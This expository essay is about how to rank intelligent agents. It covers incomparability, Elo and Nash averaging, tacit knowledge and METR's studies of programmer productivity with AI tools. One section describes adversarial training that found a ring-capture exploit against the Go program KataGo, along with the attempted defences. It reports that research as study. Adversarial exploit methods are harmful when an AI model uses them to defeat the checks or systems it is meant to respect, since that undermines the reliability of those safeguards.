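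Information can also hurt a player when nobody else receives it. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both swerve, nobody gains or loses, and if they crash, each loses 10. Suppose neither can see what the other is doing. In one equilibrium, where neither driver can gain by changing strategy alone, each goes straight 10% of the time and loses 0.1 on average. Now suppose that B will see A's choice before making its own, and A knows this. A can commit to going straight, for instance by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, and B's best reply is to swerve and lose 1. B would have done better without seeing A's choice, provided A knew that B couldn't see it.

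Extra information cannot hurt a player in a two-player zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, where one player gains whatever the other loses. Under mild conditions, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. A player who receives extra information can keep using that strategy, and the guarantee holds even if the opponent knows about the information. Marcin Pęski worked out exactly when one arrangement of information is better for a player in finite zero-sum games, and Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extended his result to a broad class of infinite ones. Extra information can still hurt a player in a negotiation, where both sides lose if talks break down.

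### Incomparable or only vague

Philosophers have asked whether some things are impossible to rank even when we know everything relevant about them. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) gives a small-improvement argument that applies to choices such as one between two very different careers, where neither seems better than the other. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would make it better than the other. Often it doesn't. In those cases the careers were not equally good to begin with, and none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" applies.

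The same test distinguishes a tie from an unranked pair. With a weight of 0.4 on the first task, A and B tie at 60, and one more point on that task gives A the lead. Someone who thinks neither agent is more intelligent, and still thinks so after A improves from 90 to 91, does not regard them as tied. Sources P and Q are also unranked rather than tied. If Q's accuracy improves from 75% to 76%, Q becomes better for every purpose than it was before, but P is still better than Q when acting costs 0.7.

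Chang thinks such pairs can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par", and are still comparable. The philosopher Boot agrees with Joseph Raz that the small-improvement argument supports incomparability instead.

Chang uses the chaining argument to show that such pairs are comparable. Applied to agents, the argument might start with a very poor version of A that is clearly worse than B, then improve that version one point at a time until it reaches A's real scores. If a single point never makes a comparable pair incomparable, A and B must be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this depends on the vagueness of "comparable", much as one can "prove" that no amount of sand is a heap by adding one grain at a time. *Parity and Comparability* also questions whether the premise about small differences assumes what Chang needs to prove. Under Blackwell's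 order, that premise is false. P is superior to Q if P detects two-thirds of the H cases, but the two are unranked if P detects even slightly fewer.

Vagueness may also explain the pattern behind the small-improvement argument. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that this pattern cannot distinguish incomparability from unclear boundaries in the meaning of "better than". Suppose the ordinary meaning of "more intelligent" allows any weight between 0.3 and 0.5 on the first task. A scores 55 at a weight of 0.3 and 65 at 0.5, while B scores 60 at every weight, so whether A is more intelligent than B depends on how we make the term precise. One more point on the first task raises A's scores to 55.3 and 65.5, and the answer still depends on the weight. The vagueness account therefore predicts the same pattern as incomparability. Chang replies that the hardest comparisons are not borderline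 cases of a vague word.

Blackwell's order is exactly defined but still leaves some pairs unranked, so a comparison can have gaps without being vague. Gaps in how we apply the everyday word "intelligent" may still come from vagueness. This makes little difference to an examiner, because either way A and B have no ranking until someone makes a further choice, and both remain clearly ahead of C.

### Squirrels, lamp posts and superhuman machines

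In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He sees no scientific evidence for a single scale that would rank animals as different as parrots, octopuses and gorillas. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do. Kelly expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

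Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, parody this kind of reasoning by applying it to size. They ask whether a machine of "human-level largeness" would need a person's height, volume or weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They conclude that no machine could be larger than a human, because there are infinitely many ways to measure size and nobody has chosen one. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts exceed human size in "narrow dimensions".

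A lamp post may be taller than a person but also thinner, so which is larger can depend on the measure. A cargo ship exceeds a person in height, volume and weight, so it is larger whichever of these we use. The parody therefore refutes the step from "there are many dimensions" to "the comparison is meaningless". *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), makes the same reply to Kelly directly. Its example is playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing and several kinds of hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of these.

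These replies show that some comparisons have a clear answer, but not that the comparison between people and machines does. A reader of the Princeton post objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. The parody also depends on agreement about what counts as a measure of size. If "closeness to 1.7 metres" counted, a cargo ship would no longer be larger than a person in every respect. Any claim that a machine is superior in every dimension requires similar agreement about which dimensions count.

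Kelly's stronger argument, which Goldfeder and colleagues also make, is that trade-offs prevent a mind that does everything from matching specialists. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, accepts that nothing can excel at everything but denies that this keeps people ahead of machines. Human brains face limits that computers don't, such as the energy the body can supply and the width of the birth canal. Suppose a person can divide 100 units of effort between two skills and puts 50 into each. A machine with 300 units must also give up some of one skill to gain more of the other, but it can put 150 into each and be better than the person at both.

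Kelly's prediction is therefore empirical, and counting dimensions cannot settle it. His examples of machine superiority were a calculator and a search engine. The general-purpose model that solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval can do far more kinds of tasks than either, though theoretical physics is still a small part of what people do.

The squirrel example also shows how strict it is to require superiority in every dimension. If memory for acorns counts at all, this rule leaves people and squirrels unranked, although hardly anyone doubts that people are more intelligent. Suppose a person beats a squirrel by 40 points on each of 99 tests and loses by 90 points on memory for acorns. The squirrel has the higher weighted average only if memory for acorns gets more than about 31% of the total weight. An examiner who rules out weights that high can rank the person higher without choosing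 exact weights.

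## Judging agents by who beats whom

If two agents can play against each other, an examiner can compare them by counting wins. Nobody has to decide how much a good memory or quick arithmetic should count, because each skill matters only as far as it affects results against the opponents. A chess player with a weak endgame, for example, loses points for it only if opponents can steer games into endgames. The rules determine who has won, so there is no answer key that could be wrong, even when both players are far better than the examiner. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that programs that have trained far beyond human level by playing themselves can really only be evaluated against each other.

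Someone still has to choose the game and the opponents. A record in chess is mainly evidence of skill at chess, and the choice of opponents can affect a ranking as much as the choice of weights does.

### Elo ratings

In the chess rating system that Arpad Elo devised, each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings gives a prediction:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

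If A is rated 200 points above B, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, A's chance of winning is 1/1.316, or about 76%. With a gap of 400 points, it is about 91%.

After each game, the system multiplies the difference between the actual and predicted results by a constant, often 32, and moves both ratings by that amount. A player given a 76% chance of winning gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. If that player really does win 76% of the time, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

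Elo ratings can also predict games between players who have never met, but only by assuming that odds multiply. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same against C, the ratings predict that A will beat C nine times for every loss. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can exactly reproduce the win probabilities for every pair in a group of players only if the odds multiply this way for every three players in the group.

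### Where one number fails

Suppose one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three earn the same rating. Equal ratings imply that each player has a 50% chance of winning any game against a rival, although every result is certain.

Balduzzi and colleagues show why this happens. Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so they reflect how many games a player wins, not whom it beats. Adding a second scissors player makes the predictions worse. If everyone plays everyone equally often and draws count as half a win, rock wins two games out of three and paper wins one out of three. Rock's rating settles about 183 points above paper's, which implies that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, even though paper wins every game between them.

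Real programs can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to results for eight Go programs, including an older program called Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Result | Actual frequency | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
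| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended system gives each player two more numbers, which we can picture as a position on a circle of playing styles. A player has an advantage over those up to half a turn ahead and a disadvantage against those behind. Rock, paper and scissors sit at equal distances around the circle, so each can beat the next. The extended system predicts individual games better than Elo, but a player's rating alone no longer determines whether it is the favourite.

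### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also propose a ranking of players that does not depend on how many copies of each style are in the pool. In their method, two imaginary managers each choose a mix of players from the pool, in any proportions, and want their mix to beat the other's on average. If one player is the favourite against everyone else, both managers choose only that player. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any uneven mix, so both choose equal thirds. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixes where neither manager can do better by changing only their own. Where several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the proportions most evenly across players.

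A player's Nash average is its average result against this mix, measured in log odds, so that a 50% chance of winning counts as zero. If the pool has a second scissors player, rock and paper each get a third of the weight and the two scissors players get a sixth each. All four score zero, so the extra player no longer makes rock look better than paper.

Very small changes in the results can still change the scores a lot. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and C beats A just over half the time. These results form a cycle, and all three players score zero. If A improves slightly and wins just over half its games against C, A is favoured against both opponents and receives all the weight. B is now judged only on its games against A, so its score falls from the equivalent of a 50% chance of winning to that of an 18% chance, although none of B's results have changed.

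Nash averaging also cannot correct for styles that are missing from the pool. If nobody plays paper, rock beats scissors and ranks first. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a diverse pool. They also note that the examiner gives up control of the weights and may have good reasons to disagree with them.

Nash averaging can also weight tasks instead of opponents. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents and 54 Atari games, a human player finished in a four-way tie with the best programs. They concluded that programs had appeared better than humans because the collection contained too many games that suited programs. The method tends to give some tasks no weight, which Lanctot and colleagues call "adversarial task selection".

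### The spinning top

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, and cycles may matter less in games that reward practice. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares such games to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much players at that level form cycles. The top is widest around the middle because there are many ways to play moderately well, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. It narrows towards both ends because few ways of playing are excellent and few lose to everyone.

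Czarnecki and colleagues prove that some cycles are very long. Suppose each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves while either side can still win or lose. Then for any table of wins and losses among 2^*n* players, there are players who would produce exactly those results. In the proof, each player uses its opening moves to encode its own number. Both players then look up who is supposed to win, and the loser lets the other win.

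In Go, each player can place stones on its own half of the board in any order, and the order can convey at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 players. Noughts and crosses allows about 5.6 bits, enough for any pattern of results among 47 players. But these players use their moves to signal their numbers, and they lose on purpose to opponents with certain numbers. The theorem shows that long cycles are possible, but they may not occur among players who are trying to win.

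To study more ordinary players, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Go on a 3×3 board and the computer game StarCraft II. For most of these games, they generated about 1,000 agents using two standard methods of searching possible moves. They varied how much the agents searched and made some of them try to lose. The StarCraft II agents came from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

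They then sorted the agents into layers. The top layer contained every agent with some weight in the Nash equilibrium of the whole pool. They removed those agents, found the equilibrium of the rest, and repeated this until no agents were left. A large layer means many different styles are needed at that level to avoid being exploited. In all nine games, the layers were largest at middling skill and smaller towards both ends. In 3×3 Go, even the strongest players needed some variety.

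The pattern did not hold for every game. In Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, the layers kept growing as skill increased.

If this picture is right, comparisons between very strong and very weak agents are safer than comparisons between agents of similar, middling skill. For example, if a difference in style is never worth more than 300 rating points, it can reverse the order of players who are 100 points apart but not of players who are 1,000 points apart. The evidence for this comes from a small sample of possible players, since noughts and crosses alone has more than 10^567 distinct strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues also warn that a program trained to beat a particular opponent may find a very weak strategy that happens to work. They mention that human players found such exploits against OpenAI's Dota 2 program.

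### A novice that beats a superhuman program

The clearest example so far comes from KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates its rating at about 4,500 with 512 steps of search per move. The top human player at the time was rated 3,845, so by Elo's formula KataGo should win about 98% of games between them.

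Wang and colleagues trained another program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's neural network would respond to any position but could not see the network's internal workings. When KataGo played without search, an early version of the adversary tricked it into ending games too soon. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with an extra rule and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness.

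The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. With 10 million steps, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and a public Go server ranked it at about novice level after more than 2,300 games.

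KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat novices. But novices can beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. In a pool of just KataGo, a novice and the adversary, Nash averaging would rate all three equally. Wang and colleagues note that this cycle conflicts with the spinning top model, which predicts that cycles fade as skill increases. The model may still describe players who are trying to play well in general, since Czarnecki and colleagues' agents had not trained to exploit one opponent.

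The adversary's method also worked for a human playing without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based program that someone else had built, the strongest available on the server at the time. He also won after giving it as many as nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. He used the same idea to beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program. These wins weaken the objection that the original contest was unfair because the adversary had played about a million training games, aimed at a program that could not learn from its defeats.

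This answers the objection about the adversary's special access, but the programs still could not adapt as human players can. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is easy to teach a novice to defend against the trick.

The world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a handicap to beat KataGo with more conventional play. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose a two-stone start for their 2026 match because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He planned to avoid fighting and protect his initial advantage of about 18 points, but lost the opening game. He won the next two, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), but said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Shin faced a later version of KataGo than the one Pelrine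 studied, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, Pelrine's nine-stone win did not depend on being a better all-round player than Shin.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding examples of the ring attack to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against an updated KataGo. The retrained adversary then won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps and 17.5% when KataGo used 100,000.

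Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. They examined later versions of KataGo trained on more examples of the attack. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds, each time training it to resist an adversary and then training the adversary to find a new way to win. Finally, they built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They trained adversaries against each defence and gave the defenders 65,536 search steps per move.

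| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo from May 2024, trained on examples of the attack | 56% |
| KataGo network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used variants of the ring attack. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to stop, but learning to resist one did not reliably protect the programs from others. Another adversary used a completely different trick, getting a 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating earlier positions kept it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

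The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But finding those attacks means training adversaries, which took 18 times as much computing over the nine rounds as training the defender.

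According to an August 2026 announcement on KataGo's training site, self-play was switching to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the older ones. Greater strength in ordinary games is little evidence that the weakness has gone, and Tseng and colleagues' own transformer was vulnerable. But the new design and two more years of training could have made attacks harder, and the 2024 win rates do not show how well the current networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them.

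### Why the rating gave no warning

KataGo's high rating accurately summarised its results against a pool of opponents, but a weakness lowers a rating only if some of those opponents exploit it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the repair attempts, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare when the program plays itself, so it has too little experience to learn them well. Its opponent in those games is a copy that has the same weakness and has not learned to exploit it.

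Games against other programs did not reveal the problem because many of those programs had learned in much the same way. Wang and colleagues' adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and another program, ELF OpenGo, in 3.5%, though it had not trained against either. These rates are low, but a novice would normally have almost no chance of beating such programs.

According to KataGo's training site, its ratings come from games among a variety of networks, partly to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but may still be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only each other. Variety helps only if the networks have different weaknesses and can exploit one another's. Nash averaging would have the same problem, because it can only reweight the opponents already in the pool.

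Even including the adversary might have made little lasting difference to an Elo rating. Suppose KataGo wins 950 of 1,000 games against opponents who all have the same rating, then loses ten in a row to an adversary that also has that rating. Fitting KataGo's rating to all 1,010 games at once reduces its lead over these opponents only from about 512 points to 480. Its predicted chance of winning the next game against the adversary would still be 94%, although we should expect it to lose. If the rating were updated after each game, KataGo would lose about 250 points during the streak, but it would regain them by going back to its usual opponents.

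An alternative is to measure how badly an agent does against the opponent best suited to beat it, which game theorists call its exploitability. A perfect Go player would have none, but the game has too many positions for anyone to compute perfect play. Training an adversary against an agent establishes only a minimum for its exploitability, because a better adversary might succeed where the first one failed. Wang and colleagues exploited weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as they knew, nobody had exploited before, although many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it or used it to analyse games since 2019.

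## Knowledge that agents use but cannot state

KataGo's rating did not reflect a serious weakness, and some philosophers and sociologists think tests of reasoning have a similar gap. They argue that skilled people rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, and that this knowledge can decide who succeeds. If so, an agent could get the top score on a written exam and still lose to a rival with the right practical experience.

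### Polanyi and Ryle on skill

Polanyi thought that a cyclist who cannot explain how he keeps his balance still knows how to coordinate his muscles, since he does it on every ride. He knows these movements only by relying on them while he attends to the ride as a whole. Polanyi called this subsidiary knowledge and contrasted it with focal knowledge, which is knowledge of what a person is attending to. Nobody can know a thing in both ways at once. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses his stroke, and someone who concentrated entirely on a skill's separate movements could not perform it.

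Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. We recognise a friend at a glance, but the description we give would usually fit millions of other people. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they have to practise at the bedside before they can recognise it in a patient.

Polanyi argued that teachers can pass on a skill without being able to state everything they know about it. Their instructions work only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered for himself something that the teacher could not tell him.

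The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. He rejected the idea that people act intelligently only by first consulting rules or facts. Consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly. If doing it well required consulting a further rule, consulting that one well would require another, and nobody could ever begin. Pavese notes in *Intelligence Socialism* that Ryle counted the skills of boxers, surgeons, poets and salesmen alike as intelligent.

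According to Pavese, the early intelligence tests by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon measured verbal, logical and mathematical skills, and the standard tests that followed have never included manual dexterity or coordination. Howard Gardner's theory of seven intelligences included bodily skill, but many psychologists replied that he was describing motor skills rather than intelligence. This dispute is partly about what the word "intelligence" means. Whether or not a surgeon's manual skill counts as intelligence, a test that leaves it out may be a poor predictor of how operations will turn out.

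### Copying a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is a study of how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique.

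Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had sent someone to work there. On two occasions, scientists tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed. Another British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

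Some authors deliberately left information out of their articles. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows that its authors have succeeded but never includes enough information for readers to do the same. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

The builders also did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of the large capacitor that stores the laser's electric charge. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put this heavy object on the bench. This made the wire to the upper electrode too long, and the wire's inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a successful laboratory had seen a frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one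 too.

Laser builders sometimes worried about details that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations found the work impossible. But lasers worked at another British laboratory, which had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

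Collins accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help, and he did not claim that written instructions could never be enough. He also accepted that a new experimental field was probably an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge. His interviews cannot fully separate tacit knowledge from secrecy, because a visit could overcome both. But secrecy does not explain all of the difficulty, since even the builders did not understand everything that made their lasers work.

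Such knowledge can take a long time to pass on. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrating sapphire loses energy. Western scientists first managed to repeat them in 1999, about 20 years later, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

### What could be written down

Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. People could in principle write down any piece of relational tacit knowledge, but it goes unstated because of the circumstances between them. For example, someone may be keeping a secret or may not realise what a listener needs to hear. Knowledge of the problem with the laser's wire is relational, since a builder who understood the problem could explain it in a sentence.

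Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, describe it as the embodied knowledge that scientists need to build or handle their equipment. Balancing on a bicycle is another example. A physicist can write equations for how a bicycle stays upright, and an engineer could use them to build a machine that rides one, but a beginner could not learn to ride by following them because nobody can calculate fast enough. Somatic knowledge can be written down in principle, but a person still has to practise to acquire it.

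Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. For example, cycling through traffic depends on what other road users expect, which varies from city to city and changes over time. People learn such knowledge by living among others. Collins thinks nobody can write it down in full, because no list of past cases determines what to do in a new one. He had made the same point about algebra in 1974. Students know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, but that a capital *X* sometimes means something different. A list of every past use of the symbol would not tell them how to use it next.

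### Programmers working on their own code

Unwritten knowledge may also help explain a surprising result from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers. They had worked on the projects used in the trial for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

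Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

| Source of the figure | Change in completion time with AI |
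|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the programmers | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, although the programmers had expected 76. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

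Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. These were the programmers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the AI's unreliable output, and its lack of unwritten knowledge about the code. One programmer said that the AI often acted like a newcomer to the project. Another said that it didn't know about an odd case in which a particular line had to stay to keep the code compatible with older versions.

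This evidence is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to separate the explanations. Someone who has spent years on a large project is likely both to be familiar with the code and to know things about it that nobody has written down. The slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers considered themselves expert in, but that could happen even if every fact about the code were in writing, because experts are already quick. Much of the knowledge the programmers described also seems to be relational, meaning that it could have been written down but wasn't. For example, someone could have added a comment explaining why the line had to stay.

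### How the result has changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

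Becker and colleagues think the true gain from AI is probably larger, because many programmers who expected a lot from it refused to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

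Other evidence suggests larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence, since the programmers in the first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make the same program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This shows how much the tools have improved, but not how people would have done without AI.

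METR also studied AI's effect on research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), it found that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The 2025 slowdown therefore applies to particular tools, people and projects, and isn't evidence of a permanent limit on what AI can contribute to skilled work.

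Missing context can still create extra work. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that 64% of surveyed maintainers of large open-source projects, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer. Many of these contributions look clean at first but do not fit the design of the wider system. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports a similar bottleneck in data from 718 firms. AI agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so the gains did not fully reach the firms' output. Neither source measures how much of the missing context was tacit.

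### Can a machine learn what nobody can state?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that machines will never match human intelligence. Smith (2024) summarises their case in *LLMs and practical knowledge*. He argues that tasks such as minding children in an unfamiliar home, settling a dispute or managing a company require practical knowledge, which people show in their actions but cannot reduce to rules. These tasks also require predicting complex systems, such as families and conversations. Smith claims that the behaviour of a complex system follows no regular statistical distribution, so data about its past are never representative of its future. He concludes that a machine that learns from data will always fail at such tasks.

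The point about practical knowledge is a good objection to machines that follow rules written by programmers. But a machine that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rules, just as Polanyi's pupil could learn what his teacher could not tell him. Smith's examples support this reply. He counts speaking a language as practical knowledge, and notes that English speakers pronounce "th" differently in "this" and "thing" without being aware of it. He also accepts that machines can already produce and interpret language, and play chess and Go at championship level.

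Language also causes difficulty for Smith's separate argument about complex systems, because he classes every conversation as a complex system. He could reply that producing language is easier than holding a conversation, and he mentions that people who reach a chatbot on the phone immediately look for a way to speak to a human. But he would still need to explain how people cope with complex systems. A babysitter has only past experience to draw on and cannot predict everything a child will do, but can usually manage by responding to what happens.

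A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. An agent that learns from examples may fail in situations that its examples rarely included, as KataGo did with ring-shaped groups.

### Measuring a skill that nobody can describe

Polanyi describes experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects began to anticipate a shock when they saw those syllables, but picked the wrong ones when asked to identify them. They had learned something from examples that they could not state, and the psychologists could detect it from their behaviour but would have missed it with a written exam.

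The TEA laser was an equally clear test of skill. Its beam could make a laboratory wall smoke, so anyone could tell whether a builder had succeeded, even without knowing how the builder had done it.

Even ordinary reasoning tests measure some tacit knowledge. Polanyi thought all knowledge ultimately relies on it, and Collins's algebra students use it whenever they solve an equation. A high score therefore depends partly on tacit knowledge, and a test misses only the tacit knowledge that its questions do not require.

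Testing a skill by its results requires agreement about what counts as success. Collins ran into this problem when he studied gravitational-wave detectors in 1972. Physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect any waves, so he could not use the results to tell who had built a good detector.

Experts can sometimes judge success even if they cannot fully state their standards. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 pieces of code by AI models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the code that had passed automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The adjustment was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Some of the rejected AI code was badly written, and some broke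 other parts of the project or did not solve the problem. METR does not regard the result as a fundamental limit on AI, since the models had only one attempt and received no feedback.

### When tacit knowledge changes a ranking

Tacit knowledge makes a ranking wrong only if it matters to the outcome and varies independently of the measured score. A test that doesn't measure it can still rank agents correctly if they all have the same tacit knowledge, if agents with higher scores also have more of it, or if the outcome hardly depends on it.

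Suppose agent A scores 80 on a reasoning test and agent B scores 70. Each agent's result in a contest is its test score plus a weight times its tacit knowledge. The weight represents how much that knowledge matters.

| A's tacit knowledge | B's tacit knowledge | Weight | A's result | B's result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 110 | 95 | A |
| 20 | 60 | 0.1 | 82 | 76 | A |
| 20 | 60 | 0.5 | 90 | 100 | B |

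In the first row, A has both the higher test score and more tacit knowledge, so counting tacit knowledge only adds to A's lead. In the other two rows, B has far more tacit knowledge, but ranks higher overall only when tacit knowledge has a weight above 0.25.

Both conditions probably held for the laser builders. Success depended on details missing from the published articles, and access to people who knew them depended partly on friendship. One North American laboratory made contact with another because a member had been best man at the wedding of someone who worked there. A physics exam would not have measured this advantage. But Collins did not compare the laboratories' scientific ability, so we don't know how well an exam would have predicted which laboratories succeeded.

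In METR's code review, applying the maintainers' standards lowered the models' scores by about 24 percentage points on average. If every model had lost the same amount, their order would not have changed. But code quality varied somewhat independently of test scores, since GPT-5's code was noticeably worse than the Anthropic models' code. METR still considers automated tests useful for comparing models.

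Whether the conditions hold can also change over time. Once someone publishes the advice to keep the laser's wire short, laboratories that have visited a successful builder lose that advantage over those that have not.

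## Information spread across many agents

Much of the information behind a working economy is easy to state, just as a laser builder who knew to keep the wire short could have said so in one sentence. But millions of people each hold a piece of it, and nobody hears more than a small part. An agent that reasons better than all of them could therefore still make worse decisions than they do.

### Hayek's argument

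Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* during a dispute about whether a socialist government could run an economy efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued in the 1930s that it could, if a planning board with enough information set prices and production targets (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025, *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*). Hayek agreed that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic for anyone who had all the relevant information, but he denied that any single mind could have it.

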